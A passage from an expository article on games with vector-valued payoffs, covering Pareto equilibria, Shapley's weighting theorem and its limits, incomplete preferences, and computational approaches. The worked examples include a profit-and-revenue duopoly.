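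Adding an objective never removes a weak Pareto equilibrium, because a deviation must then improve the new component as well as all the old ones. However, it can remove a Pareto equilibrium by breaking a tie. For example, a player who always receives 0 is indifferent among all values of x, but adding x as an objective leaves only x = 1.

### Efficient for one player, not for the group

Economists usually call an outcome Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A Pareto equilibrium instead concerns trade-offs among one player's own objectives when only that player changes strategy.

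A prisoner's dilemma with two objectives shows the difference. Each suspect wants a short sentence and a small fine. The table gives the row player's payoffs as negative numbers, with years in prison first and the fine in thousands second. The column player's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (−1, −2) | (−3, −5) |
| **Defect** | (0, −1) | (−2, −4) |

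Defecting saves a suspect a year and a thousand, whatever the other suspect does. Mutual defection is therefore an ideal equilibrium, and the only equilibrium of any of the four kinds. It gives each suspect (−2, −4), whereas mutual cooperation would give each (−1, −2).

If loyalty replaces the fine, a suspect gets 1 in that objective for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Cooperating still adds a year to the suspect's sentence. A suspect who cooperates with probability p therefore has the expected payoff (c − p, p), where c depends only on the other suspect's strategy. No two values of p give vectors that can be ranked, so every profile, pure or mixed, is a Pareto equilibrium. Mutual defection is among them, although both suspects would do better in both objectives if they both cooperated.

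### The duopoly's equilibria

Firm i's profit peaks at an output of (9 − qⱼ)/2, where qⱼ is the rival's output, and its revenue peaks 1.5 units higher, at (12 − qⱼ)/2. Producing more raises both profit and revenue below the profit peak, and producing less raises both above the revenue peak, so no output in either region is even weakly efficient. Between the two peaks, producing more lowers profit and producing less lowers revenue. The efficient replies are therefore the outputs from (9 − qⱼ)/2 to (12 − qⱼ)/2, including both endpoints.

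In a Pareto equilibrium both firms must be in their intervals, which means that

9 ≤ 2q₁ + q₂ ≤ 12 and 9 ≤ q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ 12.

These inequalities describe a parallelogram that covers one-twelfth of the square of possible output pairs. At each corner, each firm maximises one of its two objectives:

| (q₁, q₂) | Firm 1 maximises | Firm 2 maximises | Firm 1's profit and revenue | Firm 2's profit and revenue |
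|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | profit | profit | (9, 18) | (9, 18) |
| (2, 5) | profit | revenue | (4, 10) | (10, 25) |
| (4, 4) | revenue | revenue | (4, 16) | (4, 16) |
| (5, 2) | revenue | profit | (10, 25) | (4, 10) |

At (4, 4) each firm maximises its revenue given the other's output, yet both earn less revenue than at (3, 3). Of these equilibria, (3, 3) is the only one that the firms could not improve on together. Every other point of the parallelogram has a total output above 6. If both firms scale back in proportion until the total is 6, each keeps its market share while total profit and total revenue rise, so all four payoffs go up. At (3, 3) total revenue is at its maximum of 36, so no other pair of outputs gives both firms at least 18.

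The proper Pareto equilibria are the points strictly inside the parallelogram. The edges are excluded because on each of them at least one firm is at its profit peak or its revenue peak, where the ratio of gain to loss from a small change in output has no upper bound. At (3, 3), for example, firm 1 is at its profit peak. If it produces h more units, its profit falls by h², because profit is flat at its peak, while its revenue rises by 3h − h². The ratio of gain to loss is 3/h − 1, which exceeds any fixed L when h is small enough. With h = 0.1, the firm loses 0.01 of profit and gains 0.29 of revenue. A firm at its revenue peak faces the same ratio in the other direction, since it can give up h² of revenue for 3h − h² of profit.

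Inside the parallelogram, a firm's output is above its profit peak by a and below its revenue peak by b. If the firm produces h more, its profit falls by 2ah + h² and its revenue rises by 2bh − h², so the revenue gain is at most b/a times the profit loss. If it produces less, the profit gain is at most a/b times the revenue loss. L can therefore be the larger of b/a and a/b. At the centre, (3.5, 3.5), both a and b are 0.75, so L = 1 is enough.

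Properness therefore rules out equilibria in which a firm would give up any amount of one objective for the slightest gain in the other. A firm that cares only about profit would do this, so the standard Cournot equilibrium (3, 3) is not proper in this game.

No ideal equilibrium exists, because a firm would have to be at its profit peak and its revenue peak at once.

### Mixed strategies and mixed deviations

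With a single payoff per player, checking pure deviations is enough to verify an equilibrium. This still holds for ideal equilibria, where each component can be checked separately, but it fails for the other three notions. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues give a finite game in which a player at a pure equilibrium receives (4, 4) and could switch to (3, 6) or (6, 3). Neither alternative dominates (4, 4), but a coin toss between them gives (4.5, 4.5) on average, which does. The profile is therefore a Pareto equilibrium if players can use only pure strategies, but not in the mixed extension. A claim that a profile is a Pareto equilibrium is incomplete unless it specifies which deviations are allowed.

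In the duopoly, all the equilibria are pure, and allowing mixed deviations eliminates none of them. Both objectives are strictly concave in a firm's own output, so a firm that randomises would get a higher expected profit and a higher expected revenue by always producing its average output.

### Cones in place of components

Componentwise comparison suits a player about whose trade-offs nothing is known. Shapley considered only the strongest and weakest preferences consistent with that ignorance and set aside the many cases in between. A cone C of changes that the player accepts can express those cases. With the others' strategies fixed, Deepan and colleagues call a strategy x

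- efficient if no y makes u(y) − u(x) a nonzero element of C;
- weakly efficient if no y puts u(y) − u(x) in the interior of C;
- ideal if u(x) − u(y) lies in C for every y.

If C is the set of vectors with no negative component, these definitions match the earlier ones. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues point out that one definition also covers both of Shapley's notions. If C contains only the zero vector and the vectors whose components are all positive, "efficient" means what "weakly efficient" meant before.

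Whether ideal strategies are efficient, and efficient strategies weakly efficient, now depends on the cone C. Ideal strategies are efficient if C is *pointed*, meaning that it does not contain both a nonzero vector and its negative. A player who trades the two objectives one for one has the cone of all vectors with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 0, which is not pointed because it contains both (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If this player's best options are (2, 0) and (1, 1), both are ideal. The player is indifferent between them, but neither is efficient, because each differs from the other by a nonzero element of C. Efficient strategies are weakly efficient if C has an interior and is not the whole space.

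Partial knowledge of a player's trade-offs makes the cone larger. Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, consider firms for which a unit of profit is worth at least α units of sales. With revenue in the place of sales, the cone consists of the changes (y₁, y₂) in profit and revenue for which

y₁ ≥ 0 and αy₁ + y₂ ≥ 0.

The firm accepts losing up to α units of revenue for each unit of profit gained. No gain in revenue is certain to make up for a loss of profit, since a unit of profit might be worth far more than α units of revenue. Comparing payoff vectors with this cone is the same as comparing them component by component after replacing revenue with revenue plus α times profit.

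In the duopoly with α = 1, the sum of profit and revenue peaks at (10.5 − qⱼ)/2. The efficient replies therefore range from (9 − qⱼ)/2 to (10.5 − qⱼ)/2, and the Pareto equilibria fill a parallelogram with corners (3, 3), (2.5, 4), (3.5, 3.5) and (4, 2.5), which has a quarter of the area of the original. As α grows, the parallelogram shrinks towards (3, 3).

More generally, enlarging the cone can only remove Pareto equilibria, because a player still prefers any deviation they preferred before. It can only add ideal equilibria, because an ideal strategy must be at least as good as every alternative, and a larger cone makes more pairs of vectors comparable.

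### Incomplete preferences

Vector payoffs are one case of incomplete preferences, in which a person may be unable to rank some pairs of options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of expected utility theory that drops the standard assumption that preferences are complete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that if the possible prizes form a compact metric space and the other standard axioms hold, a set of utility functions represents the person's preferences over lotteries. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Each function then acts as one component of a vector payoff, though there may be infinitely many of them.

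Bade's *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) applies incomplete preferences to games. A profile is an equilibrium if no player strictly prefers a deviation. A completion of a player's preferences keeps all of them and also ranks any options they left unranked. The main theorem is that a profile is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of some game in which every player's preferences have been completed.

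Every equilibrium of a completed game is also an equilibrium of the original game, because a deviation that a player strictly prefers in the original is still strictly preferred after completion. Conversely, every equilibrium of the original game is an equilibrium of some completion. For each player, this completion ranks the equilibrium above every outcome that the player's original preferences leave unranked against it. This contradicts none of the player's existing preferences, and no deviation then ranks above the equilibrium. A completion built this way may be quite contrived, but when payoffs are concave, as in the duopoly, completions that rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the objectives are enough.

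If the players have complete preferences that the analyst does not know, the theorem lets us interpret the Pareto equilibria as the profiles that could be Nash equilibria, given what the analyst knows. If the players cannot rank all their options, the definition needs a different justification, because it assumes that a player will not switch to an option that is neither better nor worse than the current one.

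### Is an unranked option a reason to deviate?

A player who switches freely among unranked options can end up worse off, which is one argument for staying put unless a move is a definite improvement. When the rival produces 2, an output of 5 is unranked against both 4 and 3, although 4 dominates 3. A firm that moves from 4 to 5 and then to 3 has no reason to reject either move, yet it ends up with the same profit as at the start and less revenue.

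The rule also makes sense if the player is an organisation. *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* (Roemer, 2005) extended Shapley's equilibrium to general vector games and interpreted a player as a group of internal factions, each with its own component of the payoff vector as its goal. If every faction must consent to a change of strategy, the organisation changes only when no faction loses and at least one gains. In a Pareto equilibrium, no player has such a change available. In the duopoly, the owners would veto any loss of profit and the managers any loss of revenue. If the owners can overrule the managers, this defence fails, because the firm then maximises profit.

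Kokkala and colleagues object that a player with no preference between the equilibrium strategy and some alternative has no clear incentive not to deviate. The other players then have little reason to expect the equilibrium strategy, though their own strategies are efficient only against it. Kokkala and colleagues therefore study rationalizable strategies. Each player considers a set of strategies that the others might choose, and rejects one of their own strategies only if some alternative is better against everything in that set. The players also know that the others reason in this way.

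In the duopoly, this allows each firm any output from 2 to 5. If the rival's output lies in that range, 2 gives more profit and more revenue than any lower output, and 5 gives more of both than any higher one, but no output in between can be ruled out. Both firms might then produce 5, each expecting the other to produce 2. The price would fall to 2, below the unit cost of 3, and each firm would lose 5. This is not a Pareto equilibrium, because the efficient replies to 5 run only from 2 to 3.5. The Pareto equilibria cover a third of the square of rationalizable outputs, and the assumption that each firm correctly anticipates the other's output excludes the rest.

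For rationalizable strategies, unlike for equilibria, it matters whether the player has no complete ranking of the outcomes or has one that the analyst doesn't know. Kokkala and colleagues describe a player with three strategies whose opponent has two. Strategy 1 is better than strategy 3 against the opponent's first strategy, and strategy 2 is better than strategy 3 against the second. The player cannot compare enough of the other outcomes to say that either strategy is better than strategy 3 in both cases, so strategy 3 is rationalizable. But every way of completing the ranking makes either strategy 1 or strategy 2 better than strategy 3 in both cases, so a player with complete preferences would never choose strategy 3.

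Hamel and Löhne (2017), in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs*, dispute Bade's view that this extension of Nash equilibrium is the natural one, because a player may have reasons outside the model to move to a payoff that is unranked relative to the current one. They also argue that Pareto equilibria lack two properties that make equilibrium strategies attractive in ordinary zero-sum games. In those games, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, and each equilibrium strategy limits what its player can lose.

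Both properties fail in a game that Hamel and Löhne use as an example. The vectors are the row player's losses and the column player's gains:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| **Bottom** | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Bottom and Right form a Pareto equilibrium, because the row player would lose more of both goods with Top and the column player cannot rank (1, 3) against (3, 1). In another Pareto equilibrium, the row player chooses Top with probability ¼ and the column player tosses a fair coin. Combining the row player's strategy from this second equilibrium with Right does not give an equilibrium, because the row player loses (1.75, 3.25) on average but would lose only (1, 3) with Bottom. This contradicts Aumann's expectation that equilibrium strategies would be interchangeable in games of this kind.

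Playing Bottom does not protect the row player either. Pareto equilibrium gives the column player no reason to switch from Right to Left and no reason not to, but the switch would raise the row player's loss of the first good from 1 to 3.

Hamel and Löhne propose comparing strategies by all the losses the opponent could inflict. One strategy is better than another if every loss it can lead to is no greater, in any component, than some loss the other can lead to, and the reverse is not true. By this test Bottom is better than Top, because Top can lead to (4, 4), which is greater in both components than any loss Bottom can lead to.

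## Finding vector equilibria by weighting the objectives

Suppose firm 1 in the duopoly decides that a unit of profit matters three times as much as a unit of revenue. It then has a single payoff, three-quarters of its profit plus one-quarter of its revenue. If firm 2 also chooses weights, the two firms are playing an ordinary continuous game, and any equilibrium of that game is also an equilibrium of the original vector game. Other weights lead to other equilibria. It is less obvious whether every equilibrium of a vector game can be found by choosing suitable weights.

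Let λᵢ be a list of d nonnegative weights for player i, not all zero, and let player i's payoff in the weighted game be λᵢ · vᵢ, the weighted sum of the components of vᵢ. Replacing vectors with weighted sums is called *linear scalarisation*. Every equilibrium of a weighted game is a weak Pareto equilibrium, because a deviation that raised all of a player's payoffs would also raise the weighted sum. If all the weights are positive, every equilibrium of the weighted game is a Pareto equilibrium, because a deviation that raised one payoff and lowered none would raise the sum.

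If a player gives an objective zero weight, an equilibrium of the weighted game may leave the player able to improve that objective without making any other worse. The equilibrium is still a Pareto equilibrium if each player has only one best reply to the other players' strategies in the weighted game. A dominating deviation would give at least the same weighted sum, so it would be another best reply.

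None of this depends on the shape of the strategy sets or payoffs. The converse does.

### Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved the converse for finite zero-sum vector games in mixed strategies. The game is a matrix A whose entries aᵢⱼ are vectors. The row player wants every component high and the column player wants every component low. If they use the mixed strategies x and y, the expected vector is xAy = Σ xᵢaᵢⱼyⱼ. With weights α for the row player and β for the column player, their payoffs in the weighted game are α · (xAy) and −β · (xAy).

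- A pair of strategies is a weak Pareto equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of the weighted game for some nonnegative, nonzero α and β.
- It is a Pareto equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of the weighted game for some α and β whose components are all positive.

If α = β, the weighted game is zero-sum and therefore easy to solve. Some equilibria appear only when the players have different weights, however. Suppose one side is moving vehicles and the other wants to delay and destroy them. The attacker can set up a roadblock, which adds two days of delay, or an ambush, which destroys one vehicle. The convoy can take a slow route, which adds a day, or a risky one, which costs two vehicles. The entries show days of delay and vehicles lost:

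| | Slow route | Risky route |
|---|---|---|
| **Roadblock** | (3, 0) | (2, 2) |
| **Ambush** | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |

The ambush and the risky route form a Pareto equilibrium. The attacker would gain two days of delay by switching to a roadblock but would destroy one fewer vehicle. The convoy would save two vehicles by switching to the slow route but would lose a day.

In a weighted game, the attacker chooses the ambush only if a vehicle counts for at least as much as two days, and the convoy chooses the risky route only if a day counts for at least as much as two vehicles. No single pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions, so a search that gives both sides the same weights misses this equilibrium. If the two sides have different weights, the weighted game is no longer zero-sum, because they disagree about how many days a vehicle is worth.

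### The proof

Let (x\*, y\*) be a weak Pareto equilibrium and let v = x\*Ay\* be its payoff vector. With y\* fixed, let F be the set of vectors xAy\* that the row player can reach. Each row of the matrix gives one vector, and F consists of all weighted averages of these vectors, so it is a polytope, a convex set with finitely many corners. Let G consist of F and every vector obtained from a vector in F by lowering some of its components. G is also convex, and no vector in G strictly dominates v.

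Since v plus any small positive amount in every component lies outside G, v is on the boundary of G. A convex set has a supporting hyperplane at each boundary point. In the plane this is a straight line that touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. Let α be the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing away from G, so that

α · a ≤ α · v for every a in G.

No component of α can be negative, because lowering the matching component of v would then give a vector in G with a higher weighted sum. Since F is part of G, the inequality means that x\* is a best reply to y\* when the row player's weights are α. The same argument for the column player gives β.

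If (x\*, y\*) is a Pareto equilibrium, α must also have no zeros, so we need to choose the hyperplane more carefully. Because F has finitely many corners, G is a polyhedron, a set bounded by finitely many flat pieces. Let C be the smallest face of G that contains v. C might be an edge, or just v if v is a corner. Any line segment in C that ends at v can be extended a little beyond v without leaving C. Because G is a polyhedron, it also has a supporting hyperplane that touches it only in C. Let α be perpendicular to this hyperplane.

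Suppose that component k of α is zero. Lowering component k of v gives a vector a in G with the same weighted sum as v, so a lies on the hyperplane and therefore in C. Extending the segment from a to v slightly past v reaches another point of C, which equals v except that component k is higher. This point dominates v, but no vector in G dominates v at a Pareto equilibrium. So every component of α is positive.

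Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, prove the last step with linear inequalities instead of faces. They look for weights α, each at least 1, that satisfy α · (cˡ − v) ≤ 0 for every corner cˡ of F. By Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, either such weights exist or some nonnegative combination of the differences cˡ − v has no negative component and at least one positive component. When rescaled, such a combination corresponds to a mixed strategy that dominates x\*. So for any reply, either positive weights justify it or a mixed strategy dominates it.

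The proof treats one player at a time and does not rely on the players having opposed interests. Shapley so noted that a similar result holds for games that are not zero-sum, even when the two players have different objectives, though he found the case for noncooperative equilibrium less compelling in those games. The argument also works for more than two players, since it keeps everyone else's strategy fixed.

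### What changes with infinitely many strategies

Shapley warned that only the weak half of the theorem carries over unchanged to games with infinitely many strategies. The set F may then have a curved boundary, and he gave the example of a sphere, where some undominated points have no supporting hyperplane with positive weights. Lin and colleagues use a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The point (1, 0) is undominated, but the tangent there is vertical, so the weights must be proportional to (1, 0) and the second objective gets zero weight.

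The proof fails at the smallest face. The vertical line touches the enlarged set G along a ray that runs down from (1, 0), so a segment in the ray cannot be extended above that point. With a polyhedron, tilting the line slightly would separate it from the ray, but here any tilt makes the line cut into the disc.

The same thing happens in the duopoly. Let wᵢ be firm i's weight on profit and 1 − wᵢ its weight on revenue. The weighted payoff is

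wᵢqᵢ(9 − q₁ − q₂) + (1 − wᵢ)qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂) = qᵢ(12 − 3wᵢ − q₁ − q₂),

so the firm acts as if a unit cost 3wᵢ instead of 3. Its best reply is qᵢ = (12 − 3wᵢ − qⱼ)/2, and solving the two equations together gives

qᵢ = 4 − 2wᵢ + wⱼ.

As the two weights range from 0 to 1, the outputs cover the whole parallelogram of Pareto equilibria, each point exactly once. If both firms put positive weight on both objectives, the outputs cover the inside but miss the edges, where every point is also a Pareto equilibrium. For example, the standard Cournot outcome (3, 3) requires w₁ = w₂ = 1.

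At (3, 3) each firm is at its profit peak, where a slight increase in output costs almost no profit, so the increase is worthwhile for a firm that puts any weight on revenue, however small. For the same reason, (3, 3) is not a proper Pareto equilibrium. Geoffrion proved for optimisation problems with concave objectives that positive weights select exactly the properly efficient choices, so in games with concave payoffs they give exactly the proper Pareto equilibria. In the duopoly, the bound L on the ratio of gain to loss is the larger of wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ) and (1 − wᵢ)/wᵢ.

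Allowing zero weights recovers the edges, but in other games it also admits profiles that are not Pareto equilibria. If a player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives (x, 0), the weights (0, 1) make every x a best reply, although only x = 1 is efficient. With concave payoffs and infinitely many strategies, the set of Pareto equilibria therefore lies between the set found with positive weights and the larger set found with nonnegative weights.

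### Weights when some trade-offs are known

If a cone C describes the changes a player accepts, the permitted weights are the nonzero members of the dual cone, which contains every λ with λ · y ≥ 0 for all y in C. With these weights, the weighted sum never falls when the player moves to a vector they consider at least as good. Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026) state the weak half of the theorem for this case in *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*.

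If a firm values a unit of profit at least as much as α units of revenue, the dual cone contains the nonnegative weights that put at least α times as much on profit as on revenue. With α = 1, wᵢ ≥ ½. Putting weights between ½ and 1 into the formula for qᵢ gives the same smaller parallelogram as using the cone to compare payoff vectors.

A player who knows their own weights may still do better by acting on different ones if the opponent adapts. Suppose both firms care only about profit, but firm 1 acts as if w₁ = ¼. Once firm 2 has adjusted, the outputs are 4.5 and 2.25, and firm 1 earns a profit of 10.125, compared with 9 at (3, 3).

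Asadollahi and colleagues use this idea in a learning algorithm for repeated games. The player tries different weights over blocks of rounds, learns which actions do well under each, and judges the weights by how well the resulting play scores on the player's true objectives. In their experiment on a game with two equilibria, play converged to the player's preferred equilibrium about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50% when the player always acted on the true weights. They do not expect the method to improve the worst case against an opponent who works against the player.

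### Completed preferences and concave payoffs

A weighted sum is one way to complete a player's preferences. Bade's theorem in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* shows that the equilibria of a game are the equilibria of all its completions taken together. As Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues note, these completions must preserve strict preferences as well as weak ones. Otherwise a completion could make every player indifferent among all outcomes, and every profile would be an equilibrium.

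The theorem holds without any convexity assumption, but there are far too many completions to search through. Bade also showed that weighted sums are enough if concave functions represent each player's preferences. The reason is the same as in Shapley's proof. If every component of u is concave in the player's own strategy, then

u(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t u(x) + (1 − t) u(y)

in every component. Any average of two reachable vectors therefore lies at or below a third reachable vector. The set G, made up of the reachable vectors and everything below them, is then convex even if the reachable vectors alone form a curve, and there is a supporting hyperplane at every undominated point. Shapley's setting is a special case, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities.

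Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues observe that the argument needs only the convexity of G, which can hold even when the payoffs are not concave. Their version also covers general cones and payoffs in infinite-dimensional spaces.

Weighting the objectives can miss efficient choices when the payoffs are only quasi-concave. Suppose a player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives (x², (1 − x)²). The first component rises with x and the second falls, so both are quasi-concave and every x is efficient. But the weighted sum wx² + (1 − w)(1 − x)² is a strictly convex function of x, so it is maximized only at x = 0 or x = 1, and no choice of weights selects a point in between.

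### Undominated choices that no weights select

When a player has finitely many pure strategies, weighting the objectives can miss an efficient action. Suppose that, with the other players' strategies fixed, a player has three actions with payoff vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5). None of these vectors dominates another, so all three actions are efficient. With weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums are 4w, 4(1 − w) and 1.5. At least one of the first two sums is always 2 or more, so the third action never maximizes the weighted sum.

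If the player can randomise, choosing each of the first two actions with probability 1/2 gives an expected payoff of (2, 2), which dominates the third action's payoff. The third action is therefore not efficient in the mixed extension, so it does not contradict Shapley's theorem.

Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues give an example in which two firms care about profit and revenue and each can choose only a low, medium or high output. Firm 1's medium output is 6, which is its best choice in both objectives whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 can produce 1, 2 or 3 units at a cost of 1.82 each, and when firm 1 produces 6 it receives:

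| Firm 2's output | Price | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.18 | 6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.76 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.04 | 7.5 |

More output brings more revenue and less profit, so all three outputs are efficient and the game has three Pareto equilibria in pure strategies. Firm 2 prefers 2 units to 1 only if the ratio of its weight on revenue to its weight on profit is at least 3.55, and prefers 2 units to 3 only if this ratio is at most about 0.65. No weights satisfy both conditions, so none lead to the equilibrium in which firm 2 produces 2 units.

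The example is flawed because the two products are supposed to be identical, but the price doesn't depend only on total output. The price is 6 when the firms produce 6 and 1 units, while the payoff comparisons imply a price of 2.9 when they produce 4 and 3. The conclusion still holds if firm 1 can produce only 6 or 7 units and the prices at total outputs of 7, 8 and 9 are 6, 3.2 and 2.5. Firm 1 then earns more profit and more revenue from 6 units than from 7 when firm 2 produces 2, and firm 2's choices are exactly those in the table.

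Weighting misses an efficient reply here because the price drops sharply from 6 to 3.2, not because the firms can choose only a few outputs. If the firms in the earlier linear-demand duopoly could produce only whole units, weighting would still find every efficient reply, because the payoff vectors would lie on a concave curve. Against a rival output of 2, for instance, the efficient whole outputs are 4 and 5. Equal weights select 4, and a weight on revenue alone selects 5.

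### The dispute over mixed strategies

A pure equilibrium of a vector game can stop being an equilibrium once players can randomise, and Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues regard this as a weakness of the mixed extension. They call a pure equilibrium *extendable* if it remains an equilibrium when players can randomise, and they show that in a finite vector game, linear weights miss exactly the pure equilibria that are not extendable. Shapley's theorem holds for mixed strategies partly because allowing them removes the equilibria that linear weights cannot find.

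Whether those equilibria should be removed depends on how much the player values average payoffs. An even chance of producing 1 or 3 units gives firm 2 an average profit of 3.11 and an average revenue of 6.75, both higher than it gets from producing 2 units. A firm that makes this decision every month and cares about yearly totals should therefore alternate between 1 and 3.

A firm that decides only once never receives the average. If it needs a profit of at least 2.5 to pay its lenders and revenue of at least 6.3 to keep its place in the market, only an output of 2 units meets both requirements. The criticism is justified for such a firm, which needs a method that can find this equilibrium.

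### Completing preferences around one profile

The method that Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues propose starts from the definition of equilibrium. To check whether a profile x̄ is an equilibrium, we only need to compare it with the profiles that one player can reach by deviating alone. It doesn't matter how the player would rank two of those deviations against each other. A scalar payoff φᵢ therefore only has to satisfy two conditions at x̄:

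- every deviation that player i strictly prefers to x̄ has a higher value of φᵢ than x̄ has;
- every deviation with a higher value of φᵢ is one that player i strictly prefers to x̄.

If each player has such a function, x̄ is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the scalar game with payoffs φᵢ. This result does not require convexity. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues also prove that the first condition is necessary to infer an equilibrium of the original game from one of the scalar game, and that the second is necessary for the reverse inference.

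Some functions that meet the conditions are of little practical use. One assigns 1 to every deviation that the player prefers to x̄, 0 to every deviation that is equally good, and −1 to all others. This function only restates the definition of equilibrium and cannot be written down before x̄ is known.

The Gerstewitz function, which comes from vector optimisation, is more useful. It takes a reference vector ȳ and a direction e in the interior of the cone, and it measures how far ȳ can move in direction e while the player still considers the payoff vector y at least as good. With componentwise comparison and e = (1, …, 1), it is the smallest gain over the reference vector:

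φ(y) = min { y₁ − ȳ₁, …, y_d − ȳ_d }.

A weighted sum selects the payoff vectors that a straight line touches as it moves in from outside the set. The Gerstewitz function replaces the line with the corner of a quadrant, which can reach vectors in a dent in the set's boundary that the line misses. With ȳ = (1.5, 1.5), the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4) both score −1.5, while (1.5, 1.5) scores 0, so the player chooses the third action. In the example with two firms, let ȳ be firm 2's payoff vector from producing 2 units. Producing 1 unit then scores −0.4 because revenue is 0.4 lower than in ȳ, and producing 3 scores −0.72 because profit is 0.72 lower, so the firm produces 2.

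We can read the reference vector as a pair of targets, where the firm tries to do as well as possible on whichever objective compares worse with its target. Revenue minus profit is cost, so the targets imply a reference cost, here 3.64. The firm concentrates on profit when its costs are above this level and on revenue when they are below it.

For any choice of reference vectors, every equilibrium found this way is a weak Pareto equilibrium, because a deviation that raised all of a player's payoffs would also raise the smallest gain. Every weak Pareto equilibrium can be found by using the payoffs at that equilibrium as the reference vectors. Replacing weights with reference vectors therefore gives the part of Shapley's theorem about weak equilibria without assuming convexity. The search is no shorter, because there are infinitely many reference vectors too. The method also does not distinguish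 Pareto equilibria from those that are only weak, since a deviation that raises one payoff and leaves another unchanged has a smallest gain of zero.

### All the equilibria as one set of Pareto points

Even where weights are sufficient, finding every equilibrium would mean solving a separate game for each of infinitely many combinations of weights. Feinstein and Rudloff (2021) avoid this in *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* by describing all the equilibria as the Pareto points of a single optimisation problem.

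Equilibria cannot be found simply by listing all the players' payoffs in one vector and looking for its Pareto points. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a Pareto point, but the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which is not. To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, we compare it only with profiles that one player can reach alone, and the payoff vector does not show which profiles these are.

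Feinstein and Rudloff therefore add the strategies to the vector, so that each profile x corresponds to the longer vector (x, v(x)). They then define a separate comparison for each player i, in which two profiles are comparable only if all the other players' strategies are the same in both. The comparison uses only player i's payoffs, ordered by player i's own cone.

In the combined problem, one profile ranks above another if it ranks above it for at least one player. The equilibria are exactly the profiles that no other profile ranks above. This holds for every noncooperative game, with scalar or vector payoffs, and requires no convexity. It also holds when all players share a constraint.

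The combined comparison corresponds to a nonconvex cone, which rules out most algorithms for vector optimisation. But the cone is a union of convex cones, one for each player, so one can solve a separate problem for each player and keep the profiles that solve every problem. In the duopoly, the solution set of each firm's problem is the strip of output pairs at which that firm's output is an efficient reply, and the two strips overlap in the parallelogram of Pareto equilibria.

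According to the journal version of *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization*, player i's solution is just the graph of player i's best replies, and it was already well known that the equilibria are the points common to all these graphs. The practical gain is that existing software can compute the graphs when the objectives and constraints are linear. For other games, the optimisation problems can in practice be solved only approximately.

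In one of the linear examples, two players each choose two numbers, have two objectives and face shared constraints. Feinstein and Rudloff find that the equilibria form four overlapping polyhedra with eight corners in total. Six of the corners are equilibria when both players weight their objectives equally. The other two are equilibria under unequal weights. One is an equilibrium when, for example, player 1 counts only the second objective and player 2 only the first. The other is an equilibrium when player 1 counts the first objective twice as much as the second and player 2 weights both equally.

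All the corners of one polyhedron are equilibria under equal weights, but some of the points between them are equilibria only under other weights. Solving the equally weighted game and then including every point between its equilibria would therefore not be a reliable way to find the vector equilibria.

### Games that last several steps

Lin and colleagues extend Shapley's theorem to Markov games, in which the players move through a finite set of states over a fixed number of steps. At each step, the current state and everyone's actions determine each player's vector of rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy specifies the probability of each action in each state at each step. The player's payoff vector is their expected total reward.

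As in the earlier theorem, the Pareto equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the games with positive weights. The weak Pareto equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the games with nonnegative weights, where each player has at least one positive weight.

Shapley's proof does not apply directly, because expected totals are not linear in a player's policy. Suppose a player enters a room with probability p and, once inside, opens a box with probability r. The player gets the contents with probability pr, so averaging two policies does not average their payoffs. The policy p = r = 1 gives probability 1 and p = r = 0 gives 0, but their average, p = r = ½, gives ¼ instead of ½.

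Lin and colleagues instead describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. In the example, pr is one of the entries. A list comes from some policy exactly when it satisfies finitely many linear conditions: no entry is negative, the game begins in the given state, and the probability of being in a state equals the total probability of arriving there from the step before. Expected rewards are linear in the entries, so the payoff vectors that a player can reach against fixed opponents form a polytope, and the rest of the proof applies.

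The theorem also gives a measure of how far a profile is from being a weak Pareto equilibrium. The measure is the largest amount by which any player could raise all of their payoffs at once by deviating. It is zero exactly at the weak Pareto equilibria, and it never exceeds the largest gain from deviating in any weighted game whose weights add up to 1 for each player. An approximate equilibrium of any such game is therefore an approximate weak Pareto equilibrium of the vector game.

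No similar measure works for Pareto equilibria. If a player receives (0, 0) and could get (1, 0), the profile is not a Pareto equilibrium, but the player can gain only λ₁ in the weighted game, and λ₁ can be arbitrarily small while remaining positive. If the rules of the game are known, an exact test is to maximise each player's total gain over all objectives while allowing none of them to fall. The profile is a Pareto equilibrium if this maximum is zero for every player.

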